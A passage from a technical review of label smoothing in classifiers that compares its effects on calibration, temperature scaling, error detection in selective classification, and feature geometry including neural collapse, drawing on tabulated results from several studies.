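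The smoothed Transformer was better calibrated than the hard-target one and its BLEU score was half a point higher, but its likelihood was worse. Müller and colleagues tried to separate these effects by varying the temperature of both networks. Raising the temperature of the hard-target network lowered its ECE and improved its BLEU score slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed network, so calibration explains only part of the gain in BLEU. Changing the temperature of the smoothed network in either direction worsened both its calibration and its BLEU score. The hard-target network had the better likelihood at every temperature.

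The smoothed targets alone could account for the loss in likelihood. A network that has learned the true probabilities of the next word piece, and mixes them with the uniform distribution as the smoothed loss requires, gives each piece at least 0.9 times its true probability at $\alpha = 0.1$. Its negative log-likelihood therefore rises by at most $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 per piece. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the maximum is 0.22. In the original Transformer experiments, the rise in perplexity corresponds to an increase in negative log-likelihood of 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.16 at $\alpha = 0.2$. Both are below the maximum, so they don't show that the smoothed networks learned less about German.

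Changing the temperature can't exactly reverse this mixing. Recovering the original probabilities would require subtracting the same small amount from each mixed probability and rescaling the results, whereas a temperature change raises every probability to the same power before rescaling. This may partly explain why no temperature closed the gap in likelihood.

Smoothing also affects the length of translations. Even where the next piece is certain, a network that matches its targets gives it a probability of about 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of twenty such pieces gives 0.12, and twenty-five gives 0.07, so the search favors shorter sentences unless the system corrects for length, as translation systems usually do. This bias would tend to lower translation quality, so it can't explain the rest of the gain in BLEU, which most likely comes from better top predictions. Chorowski and Jaitly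 also found better top predictions when they smoothed the targets of their speech network.

### Smoothing together with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes little compute, so an engineer can use it on a smoothed network as well as on an unsmoothed one. Müller and colleagues did not report ECE on images for the two together. Guo and colleagues tested the combination on three image datasets with $\alpha = 0.05$, using 20 bins to compute ECE. STL-10, like CIFAR-10, has ten classes. The table gives ECE in percent, followed by the best-fitting temperature for each network.

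| Dataset | Hard targets, raw | Smoothed, raw | Hard targets, scaled | Smoothed, scaled | T, hard targets | T, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13 | 3.78 | 1.41 | 1.89 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89 | 6.73 | 5.56 | 6.52 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| STL-10 | 10.51 | 12.51 | 1.30 | 2.12 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Before scaling, smoothing improved calibration on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worsened it on STL-10. After scaling, the smoothed network was worse calibrated than the unsmoothed one on all three. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the tighter clusters that smoothing produces, which leave the network overconfident in some of its mistakes.

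Their networks trained for 800 epochs, far longer than usual, on images without random cropping or flipping, a setup that encourages overfitting. With hard targets on CIFAR-10, the overall test loss fell throughout training, but after epoch 350 both the loss on misclassified images and the ECE rose. The table also doesn't include the spread between training runs, so a difference such as 1.41 against 1.89 could be partly chance. The fact that the smoothed network did worse on every dataset is more informative than any single difference.

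A fitted temperature above 1 means that the network was overconfident, and one below 1 means that it was underconfident. All three hard-target networks were overconfident. The smoothed network was still slightly overconfident on CIFAR-100, but slightly underconfident on CIFAR-10. On STL-10 it was very underconfident, and its logits had to be scaled up by two-thirds to correct this. Its error there was slightly larger than the hard-target network's, which was also large.

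### Why smoothing can overshoot

With unlimited training data, smoothing would make calibration worse, because the best prediction under the smoothed loss mixes the true probabilities with the uniform distribution. If an input's most likely class has a true probability $c$, the network's confidence is then too low by

$$\alpha\left(c - \frac1K\right)$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing trains a network to give 86.5 percent confidence to an answer that has a 95 percent chance of being correct, and 46 percent to one that has a 50 percent chance. A loss is a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and Horowitz and Gal note that the smoothed loss is not one.

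Smoothing biases a network toward underconfidence, which improves calibration in practice because large networks that overfit their training data are overconfident on new data. The result depends on the size of these two errors. If a network would have been overconfident by 15 points, as on CIFAR-100 in 2019, smoothing has a large error to correct. If it was already close to calibrated, the same $\alpha$ makes it underconfident.

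Weight decay also lowers confidence. Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which training can set each example's features freely, with a penalty on the size of the features and the class templates. In their solution, each wrong class gets probability $(\alpha + d)/K$, where $d$ grows with the strength of the penalty, so the penalty acts like extra smoothing. If $d$ were 0.1, a network with $\alpha = 0.05$ would have the same confidence on its training data as an unpenalized one with $\alpha = 0.15$. If $\alpha + d$ reaches 1, the best features and templates are zero and the network gives every class the same probability. In their experiments, features and templates were also smaller at larger values of $\alpha$. They attribute the poor raw calibration on STL-10 to exceptionally small features and templates.

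Choosing $\alpha$ by accuracy alone may produce a network whose raw probabilities are badly calibrated, because accuracy may change very little even when $\alpha$ is too large. Guo and colleagues found that the test error was stable for values from 0.02 to 0.8. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.8$, the target for the labelled class is only 0.28, so a network could be right nine times out of ten with a confidence of about 28 percent.

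### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Horowitz and Gal's comparison, from October 2026, is the most useful test of whether the 2024 result holds more widely. They trained networks on images, text and tables of numbers in eleven combinations of network and dataset, and repeated most runs with four random seeds. For smoothing they tried $\alpha = 0.05$ and $0.1$ and kept the value with the better negative log-likelihood on validation data. They also included standard image augmentation. Their ECE figures for seven of the settings, in percent, are:

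| Setting | Hard targets, raw | Smoothed, raw | Hard targets, scaled | Smoothed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 2.46 | 3.98 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.75 | 1.64 | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 5.90 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 5.75 | 4.63 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 5.72 | 2.32 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| Covertype (table, 7 classes) | 1.14 | 3.23 | 1.27 | 1.19 |
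| Helena (table, 100 classes) | 1.36 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 1.33 |

Smoothing lowered the raw ECE in eight of the eleven settings, though in two of those eight the change was smaller than the spread between runs. After temperature scaling, the smoothed network had a higher ECE than the unsmoothed one in at least eight settings. The pattern in Guo and colleagues' table therefore also holds with shorter training, augmented images and repeated runs, and it extends to text. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, temperature scaling raised the smoothed network's ECE from 1.39 to 2.52 percent. This can happen because the procedure chooses the temperature that maximizes likelihood on validation data, which doesn't guarantee a lower ECE on the test set.

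The settings where smoothing raised the raw ECE fit the account of two offsetting errors. On Covertype, a forest-land dataset, the hard-target network was almost perfectly calibrated, so there was no overconfidence to correct. With seven classes and an accuracy of about 90 percent, $\alpha = 0.05$ should lower a well-fitted network's confidence by about 3.8 points, and the measured ECE was 3.23. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ResNet-50 was right 94.6 percent of the time. If the selected $\alpha$ was 0.1, its target probability for the correct class was only 91 percent, and the gap between that target and its accuracy would account for most of the ECE of 3.98.

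Smoothing often improved accuracy but worsened likelihood, as it did in translation. Accuracy rose in ten of the eleven settings, usually by less than a percentage point. However, in all five image settings, the smoothed network had a worse negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 93.7 to 94.6 percent while the scaled negative log-likelihood rose from 0.186 to 0.219. But both measures improved substantially on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts, with accuracy rising from 76.9 to 83.2 percent and the scaled negative log-likelihood falling from 0.731 to 0.636.

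Smoothing did better on the Brier score than on the negative log-likelihood. Before scaling, the smoothed network's Brier score was as good as or better than the hard-target network's in all eleven settings. With ten classes, giving the correct class of an easy image a probability of 0.91 instead of 1 adds 0.094 to the negative log-likelihood but only 0.009 to the Brier score. Most CIFAR-10 images are easy, so this penalty is a large part of the total negative log-likelihood there. Whether smoothing appears to improve a network's probabilities depends partly on which score a paper reports.

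### Using the probabilities

Some benchmarks test how useful a network's probabilities are for a task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, present a software library for handling uncertainty and use it to compare more than twenty methods. They class label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.1$) as a calibration method but score it on practical tasks and don't report its ECE. One of these tasks is active learning, in which a network starts with a small set of labelled examples and repeatedly selects others for a person to label. Here it selected the examples where its top two probabilities were closest.

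Average accuracy over all the rounds was slightly higher with smoothing than without it or with temperature scaling. On a dataset of capital letters, the figures were 97.1 percent with smoothing, 95.9 percent without it and 94.6 percent with temperature scaling. In the same order, they were 89.3, 89.0 and 87.0 percent on a synthetic table of numbers, and 81.9, 81.5 and 80.0 percent on CIFAR-10. The comparison had no smoothed network trained on randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear whether the smoothed network chose better examples or learned more from the ones it had. In the same benchmark, smoothing did worse than plain training at ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong.

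Methods that correct probabilities after training have also improved. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) introduces SMART, which lowered the ECE of networks trained with $\alpha = 0.05$ and with several other losses. On ImageNet, it reduced ECE from 3.65 to 0.52 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 5.62 to 0.48 percent for a vision transformer. If calibration is the only goal and suitable held-out data is available, these results leave little reason to change the training targets.

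### When the data change

Temperature scaling relies on held-out data that resemble the inputs the network will receive in use, a weakness that label smoothing might not share. If a hospital fits a temperature to scans from one machine and then buys another, the old value may no longer suit the new scans. Researchers call such a change in the inputs dataset shift.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations. They combined five training methods, including label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$, with ten methods of correcting the probabilities afterward. They used the same $\alpha$ for every task, chosen for its average calibration on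 unshifted data, because engineers can't tune for a shift before it happens.

Combining label smoothing with entropy regularization, a penalty on confident predictions, gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities under shift, so smoothing is useful when nobody will correct the probabilities later. With a correction step, special training losses were no longer needed, even though the correction used data from before the shift. For a single network, the most effective strategy was adding a few images unrelated to the task to the correction data. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whatever the calibration method.

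Roschewitz and colleagues also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on data like the training data. A network usually makes more mistakes on shifted images, so its confidence should be lower on them. But the amount of smoothing is set during training, so the same reduction also applies to images like the training images and can make the network underconfident on them.

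## Telling likely errors from likely successes

A clinic that sends its low-confidence scans to a radiologist needs more than calibrated confidence. The network must also be less confident on its mistakes than on its correct answers. Otherwise the radiologist rereads scans that the network got right while the mistakes go through. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose three networks each read 100 scans and get 80 right:

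| Network | Confidence | ECE | Errors among the 60 most confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | about 12 |
| B | 95% on 60 answers (57 right), 57.5% on 40 answers (23 right) | 0 | 3 |
| C | 65% on the 80 right answers, 55% on the 20 wrong ones | 39% | 0 |

A and B are perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence doesn't help choose which scans to check. C has by far the worst ECE, but a 60 percent confidence threshold perfectly separates its errors from its correct answers.

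Zhu, Cheng and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2022) that the goals of calibrating confidence and detecting errors can conflict. Expected calibration error (ECE) is lowest when accuracy matches confidence, so that three in ten answers at 70 percent confidence are wrong. Errors are easiest to detect when every wrong answer has lower confidence than every right one.

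### Coverage and risk

Selective classification means answering only when the model is confident enough and rejecting the other inputs, which can then go to a person. The user sets a confidence threshold, and two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted answers}}{\text{all answers}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong accepted answers}}{\text{accepted answers}}$$

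At a threshold of 90 percent, network B has 60 percent coverage and 5 percent risk. With no threshold, its coverage is 100 percent and its risk is its ordinary error rate, 20 percent. The risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage, and a lower curve is better. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages. An engineer can draw the curve on held-out data, find the highest coverage with a tolerable risk, and set the threshold there.

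The curve depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the answers. Xia and colleagues note that raising every confidence to the thousandth power would ruin calibration but leave the curve unchanged. Label smoothing can therefore make selection worse only by changing this order, not by lowering confidence overall.

Another common measure of how well confidence ranks answers is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking no better than chance scores 50 percent, and a perfect one scores 100 percent.

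Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose that in a ten-class problem, one image has a top logit 1 above a single rival and far above the other eight, which gives a confidence of 73 percent. Another has a top logit 3 above all nine others, which gives 69 percent. At $T = 2$ the two confidences are 62 and 33 percent, but at $T = 0.5$ they are 88 and 98 percent, so the order reverses. In practice this matters little. When Zhu and colleagues fitted a temperature on validation data, the AUROC of their hard-target networks fell slightly, and even the best possible temperature, chosen on the test data, hardly raised it.

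### Smoothing worsens the ranking

Zhu and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with hard targets and with label smoothing. AUROC is in percent, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Dataset and network | AUROC, hard targets | AUROC, smoothed | AURC, hard targets | AURC, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 9.9 | 24.5 |
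| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.2 | 85.3 | 4.9 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9 | 84.5 | 6.2 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0 | 86.0 | 8.3 | 18.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 93.9 | 111.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.8 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvMixer | 86.3 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 83.5 |

Smoothing worsened both measures in all eight settings, by a lot on CIFAR-10 and much less on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with an 18-layer network, the AUROC fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 percent.

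Differences in the number of errors, which affect AURC even when the ranking is perfect, don't explain these results. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a perfect ranking would have given an AURC of 2.0 with hard targets and 1.9 with smoothing, so nearly all of the rise from 9.9 to 24.5 came from worse ranking.

Zhu and colleagues also set the threshold to accept 95 percent of the right answers and counted the errors that it also accepted. On this measure, smoothing did slightly better than hard targets in four of the eight settings. Smoothing therefore does most of its harm among the most confident answers, the ones a cautious user relies on.

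Xia and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also trained DeepLabV3+, which assigns a class to every pixel, on the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes. They varied only $\alpha$ between runs and measured the curves on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and on 5,000 random pixels from each of 400 street scenes.

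At high coverage, the smoothed models had slightly lower risk than the hard-target models. As coverage fell, they soon had higher risk than the hard-target models, and a higher $\alpha$ made the gap larger. When Xia and colleagues allowed only 1 percent error on ImageNet, the smoothed models accepted almost no images, because even their most confident answers contained too many mistakes.

The harm was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined the 40,000 photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, on which they expected the networks to do worse. They then looked at the 10 percent of images (9,088) on which each network was most confident. Each cell for photographs and sketches shows how many images the network accepted, with errors in brackets.

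| Network | α | Photographs | Sketches | Total errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 7,940 (94) | 1,148 (74) | 168 | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 7,422 (174) | 1,666 (296) | 470 | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 6,808 (225) | 2,280 (549) | 774 | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 6,726 (258) | 2,362 (647) | 905 | 10.0% |
| ViT-S | 0 | 8,529 (90) | 559 (35) | 125 | 1.4% |
| ViT-S | 0.1 | 8,229 (158) | 859 (102) | 260 | 2.9% |
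| ViT-S | 0.2 | 7,927 (196) | 1,161 (161) | 357 | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 0.3 | 7,618 (254) | 1,470 (294) | 548 | 6.0% |

With the ResNet-50, the standard smoothing setting of 0.1 nearly tripled the accepted errors, and 222 of the 302 extra errors were sketches. Accepted errors on photographs nearly doubled, although the network accepted fewer photographs. Over the whole combined set, smoothing lowered the error rate, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the smoothed network.

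The transformer's errors rose less. Xia and colleagues trained all their transformers with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Zhu and colleagues had proposed such "flat minima" as a remedy for poor ranking. On their ResNet-110, combining sharpness-aware minimization with weight averaging raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.8 to 93.8 percent and cut the ECE from 4.1 to 0.5 percent, so calibration and ranking can improve together. Smoothing still harmed the transformers trained with sharpness-aware minimization, so the method doesn't prevent the harm, though it might reduce it.

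In one street scene, both the smoothed and the hard-target network labelled part of a sidewalk as road. The hard-target network was much less confident in that label, so a driving system that checked confidence would have had some warning.

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller problems. A DenseNet on CIFAR-100 gave the same result. On movie reviews, smoothing lowered the overall error rate but worsened the AURC. On two tables of customer data, the effect was weaker, and there were too few errors to estimate the curves well. The reviews and tables have only two classes, and for these they used $\alpha = 0.6$, which makes the targets 0.7 and 0.3. That is far more smoothing than normal, so these runs show the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

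Later work reports similar results. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that many methods for detecting inputs from unknown classes also make right and wrong answers harder to separate. A 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, using different data and code, also found that models trained with label smoothing ranked their answers worse than plainly trained ones.

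Smoothing may also explain why earlier surveys of pretrained ImageNet models found that many accurate ones were surprisingly poor at selective classification. Xia and colleagues checked the published training code and found that the recipes for several of these models, including EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt, used smoothing. Some of the recipes also used Mixup, which may harm ranking too, so this is much weaker evidence than the experiments that varied only $\alpha$.

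### Why likely errors keep a high top logit

The best prediction under the smoothed loss lowers every confidence but keeps their order, so a network that learned its targets exactly would rank its answers by confidence as well as one that learned the true probabilities. The harm to this ranking must therefore come from inputs on which the network's probabilities are wrong.

Xia and colleagues explain it with the suppression gradient, the part of the slope that smoothing adds, $\alpha(\bar\pi_k - 1/K)$ for class $k$. For the class that the network predicts, the true probability $\bar\pi_k$ is simply the chance that the prediction is right, $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The suppression of the top logit is therefore

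$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{sup}}}{\partial z_{\max}} = \alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

A larger value means a stronger push down. The last term is the same for every logit and has no effect on the probabilities.

A network can be equally confident on two images even though its prediction has a 5 percent chance of being wrong on the first and a 50 percent chance on the second. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 1000$, the suppression is 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.0001, or about 0.095, on the first image and 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.0001, or about 0.050, on the second. Smoothing therefore pushes the top logit down almost twice as hard on the first image, where the prediction is probably right. Over many training steps, this moves likely errors up the ranking relative to likely successes. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the two values are 0.285 and 0.150, so their difference is three times as large, which is consistent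 with the greater harm at higher $\alpha$.

The result is similar with the actual training labels, where each prediction is either right or wrong. Smoothing pushes the largest logit down when the prediction is right and very slightly up when it is wrong. MaxSup removes this difference by penalizing the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the labelled class.

Xia and colleagues checked the explanation by comparing right and wrong answers that had the same softmax confidence. In the ResNet-50 trained on hard targets, both groups had about the same top logits. In the one trained with label smoothing, wrong answers had higher top logits than right ones. The transformer and the street-scene network showed a similar pattern, though less clearly.

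The gradients are good evidence that smoothing treats errors differently from correct predictions, but they describe training images, and the ranking problem concerns new ones. A large network eventually classifies almost all of its training images correctly, so late in training few of them receive the weaker suppression that applies to errors. Xia and colleagues measured the effect on images outside the training set and take this as a sign that it carries over, but they didn't test how.

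### Normalizing the logits

The extra information in the top logit makes a repair possible. Cattelan and Silva proposed in 2024 to replace the softmax confidence with a normalized top logit. The method subtracts the mean from the logits, then divides the largest by the overall size of the logit vector:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max_k z'_k}{\big(\sum_k |z'_k|^m\big)^{1/m}}, \qquad z'_k = z_k - \bar z$$

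Xia and colleagues used the AURC on held-out data to choose the exponent $m$, a whole number between 1 and 8. The method changes only the score used to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the predicted class stays the same.

Suppose a network has 1,000 classes. For one image, the top logit is 10, the second-highest is 6, and the other 998 are 0. For another image, the top logit is 11, the second-highest is 7.94, and the rest are 0. The softmax gives both predictions a confidence of 94 percent. With $m = 5$, the normalized score is 0.985 for the first image and 0.965 for the second, so the second prediction now ranks as less certain.

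In the first image, most of the remaining 6 percent of probability is spread thinly over the 998 classes with a logit of 0. In the second, most of it goes to one other class with a high logit. The top softmax probability doesn't distinguish these cases. The fifth power makes logits near zero contribute almost nothing to the score, so the score mainly reflects how close the second-highest logit is to the highest.

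Xia and colleagues prove a simpler version of this. If all logits are positive, adding the same positive constant to each leaves the softmax unchanged but lowers the normalized score. Subtracting the mean would cancel such a shift, but in trained networks the few largest logits vary much more than the rest, as in the example. At a given softmax confidence, inputs with a higher top logit usually had a lower normalized score.

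In a smoothed network, wrong answers have higher top logits than right answers with the same confidence, so normalization moves the errors down the ranking. In a hard-target network, the top logits are about the same, so they don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. In the experiments, normalization brought the risk–coverage curves of the smoothed models close to those of the hard-target models and made little difference to the hard-target models. The smoothed models kept their slightly lower error rate at full coverage.

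Cattelan and Silva suggested that normalization helps underconfident models by reducing the influence of the low-ranking logits. Xia and colleagues consider this incomplete because low confidence on both right and wrong answers does not explain why normalization changes their scores by different amounts, as it must to improve the ranking.

Even after normalization, a large group of misclassified pixels in one street scene kept a high rank. These pixels lay where the surface of the median strip changed, and the hard-target network was also confident about them. The normalized score is also not a probability, so a doctor can't use it to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Choosing $m$ requires labelled held-out data, as temperature scaling does.

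### Lost information about difficulty

In 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang suspected in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that smoothing erases something useful, because smoothed networks gained little from correction after training. They trained a 32-layer convolutional network on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a small text network on 20 Newsgroups, with five runs for each setting. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.09 and kept the one with the lowest ECE on the test data, which favors smoothing in the comparison before correction.

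They then corrected each network in two ways. One was temperature scaling. The other was histogram binning, which sorts the answers into bins by confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy of that bin on validation data. The ECE figures are in percent:

| Dataset (α) | Targets | Raw | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (0.01) | Hard | 3.03 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.82 |
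| | Smoothed | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.70 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (0.05) | Hard | 6.43 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 2.51 |
| | Smoothed | 2.72 | 2.54 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 (0.09) | Hard | 19.53 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 2.19 |
| | Smoothed | 2.27 | 1.37 | 2.01 | 1.04 |
| 20 Newsgroups (0.09) | Hard | 20.82 | 3.11 | 2.52 | 4.18 |
| | Smoothed | 5.85 | 5.22 | 2.67 | 1.06 |

Before temperature scaling, smoothing was much better on every dataset. After scaling, the hard-target network was clearly better on three of the four and level on CIFAR-100. Scaling did little for the smoothed networks because their fitted temperatures were close to 1. Their average confidence was about right, and a single temperature can't correct the remaining error. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed network was still overconfident on its least certain answers. Later comparisons by Guo and colleagues and by Horowitz and Gal also found that smoothed networks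 did worse after scaling.

Part of this gap in ECE may come from the shape of the smoothed probabilities rather than from lost information, because temperature scaling can't undo the mixing with the uniform distribution. After histogram binning, which can correct any shape, the gap was 0.2 points or less on three of the datasets. But this doesn't rule out a loss of information, because binning would give even a network with the same confidence on every answer an ECE near zero.

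Wang and colleagues looked for the loss more directly. Networks tend to learn easy examples early in training and hard ones late, so the researchers measured the difficulty of each training image in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by its "learned epoch", the epoch from which the network classified it correctly until the end of training. They then compared this with the image's top logit after training.

With hard targets, the top logits covered a wide range and differed partly between images learned early and images learned late. With smoothing, the logits lay close together, and the two groups were hard to tell apart. This overlap between easy and hard images matters because no temperature can separate images that have the same logits. The narrow range alone would not matter, since a temperature can widen it again.

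This suggests another reason for the poor ranking in Xia and colleagues' experiments. Hard targets keep raising the top logit of an easy image long after the network has classified it correctly, so the size of the logit reflects how early the network learned the image. Smoothing stops this growth once the top logit exceeds the others by a fixed gap, and harder images later reach the same gap. This explanation doesn't require the network to make training errors. It is compatible with the explanation based on the suppression gradient, and neither group ran an experiment that separates the two.

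Changes in the ECE during training give some support to this account. Wang and colleagues computed the ECE after every epoch, using the best temperature for that epoch. With smoothing, the ECE fell at first and then rose. The rise began at about the tenth epoch on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and around the first cut in the learning rate on the other two datasets. A larger $\alpha$ made the rise earlier and steeper. They conjecture that the network was by then fitting the hard examples while the penalty lowered its confidence on the easy ones.

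They also trained on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. With more data, the network became more accurate and the $\alpha$ that gave the best ECE became smaller. They conclude that smoothing improves calibration by lowering the average confidence to the average accuracy, but does little to fit confidence to individual examples.

If penalizing confidence erases information, rewarding it might preserve more. The simplest way to reward it is to make $\alpha$ negative. With ten classes and $\alpha = -0.1$, the target is 1.09 for the labelled class and −0.01 for each of the others. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the probabilities of the wrong classes approach zero. Wang and colleagues found that even small negative values led to very low accuracy or failed training, and Xia and colleagues couldn't get stable runs either.

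Wang and colleagues designed a loss that gives more weight to examples on which the network is already confident, $-(1+p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$. Before temperature scaling, networks trained with it were generally more overconfident than those trained with the ordinary loss. After scaling, their expected calibration error was lower on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN.

Later work has looked for where in the network this information disappears. Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of each layer of networks that had learned CIFAR-100, and measured each classifier's ECE after temperature scaling. The ECE fell from the lowest layers upward, then rose sharply in the last few. In an 18-layer network, layers 15 and 17 gave almost the same accuracy, but layer 17 had a much higher ECE after scaling. Wang and Zhang attribute the rise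 to the top layers compressing their activations too much, and they reduce it by freezing those layers one after another during training. Their experiments varied weight decay, not label smoothing, so they support the explanation for smoothed networks only indirectly.

In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) build on this work by training the last layer with a lower learning rate than the rest of the network, using the same data and loss. On house numbers and the two CIFAR datasets, this and related versions mostly matched or beat separate correction after training, although many of the differences were within the spread between runs. The method needs neither held-out data nor a penalty on confidence.

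## How the features of each class are arranged

Compression in the top layers removes variation within each class and changes where the classes lie relative to one another. Label smoothing largely determines the resulting arrangement, because each logit measures how close an example's features are to a class template, and the smoothed target sets how far apart the logits should be.

### From logits to positions

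Suppose that all the templates have the same length and all the biases are equal. Expanding the squared distances then gives

$$z_y - z_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|h-w_k\|^2 - \|h-w_y\|^2\big)$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the logit gap that minimizes the loss is 4.51, so the squared distance from an example's features to each wrong template should be 9.02 greater than the squared distance to the correct template.

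With ten classes, there are nine such conditions, one for each wrong class. Together they fix the position of the features along the nine directions in which the templates differ. An 18-layer ResNet has 512 features, which leaves 503 directions along which the features can move without changing the difference between any two logits.

Hard targets don't fix where an example's features lie, so examples of the same class can end up at different distances from the wrong classes, some closer to one and some closer to another.

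### Three classes at a time

Müller and colleagues devised a way to see this in a plot, although the features have hundreds of dimensions:

1. Pick three classes and take their templates from the last layer.
2. Find two perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane through the three templates. One can take the difference between two of the templates, then the difference between the third and one of those two, remove the part that points along the first vector, and rescale both to length 1.
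3. Multiply the features of each example from the three classes by the two unit vectors. The two results are the example's coordinates on the plot.

The plot discards every direction outside the plane, but it keeps everything that affects the differences between the three logits except the biases, because the differences between the templates lie in the plane.

Müller and colleagues plotted the features of three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, automobiles and birds. With hard targets, each class formed a distinct but broad cluster. With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the clusters of training images were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Beavers, dolphins and otters from CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, except that the hard-target clusters also lay much further out.

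For three unrelated ImageNet classes (a fish called the tench, meerkats and cleavers), the plot looked like the earlier ones. ImageNet also has many classes that resemble each other, including several breeds of dog. Müller and colleagues then plotted toy poodles and miniature poodles together with the tench. With hard targets, the two poodle clusters lay close together, each spread evenly in all directions. With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc. Neither network separated the two kinds of poodle cleanly, even on the training images.

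The arc follows from the targets. With 1,000 classes, the target probability of "tench" is 0.0001 for every poodle photograph. If a photograph clearly shows a toy poodle, the toy poodle logit should be 9.1 above the other two. If it could equally be either breed, each breed should get a probability of about 0.45, and both poodle logits should be 8.4 above the tench logit. Halfway along a straight line between the two poodle clusters, the poodle logits would be only about 4.6 above the tench logit. Ambiguous photographs therefore have to lie beyond that line, on the side away from the tench, and together they form the arc.

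The hard-target plot also showed a gradual transition from the poodles to the tench, so one could measure how much a given poodle resembled a tench. Label smoothing almost erased this information, which matters for distillation.

These plots show a few classes that the researchers chose, in one plane at a time. Judging a whole network requires measures that cover all the classes.

### Neural collapse

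The regular triangles belong to a more general pattern, which also appears without smoothing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks with hard targets, using three convolutional designs on seven image datasets. They kept training well after the networks had learned to classify almost every training image correctly. Four things happened in this late phase, which they called neural collapse:

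- NC1: the features of each class shrink toward their class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally spaced.
- NC3: the class templates line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the features.

In NC2, the class means form a simplex. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, which gives the widest angle that all pairs can share. This angle is 120 degrees for three classes, 96.4 degrees for ten and 90.06 degrees for 1,000, so with many classes the means are almost perpendicular.

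Papyan and colleagues balanced the datasets and trained without data augmentation for 300 or 350 epochs. While the features collapsed, the networks generally kept improving in test error and in resistance to small image changes designed to mislead them. But longer training, rather than the collapse, could have caused both improvements.

Guo and colleagues use three numbers to measure how far a network has collapsed, all of which are zero at full collapse. NC1 compares two covariance matrices. One, $\Sigma_W$, describes how examples scatter around their class mean $\bar h_k$, and the other, $\Sigma_B$, describes how the class means scatter around the overall mean $h_G$:

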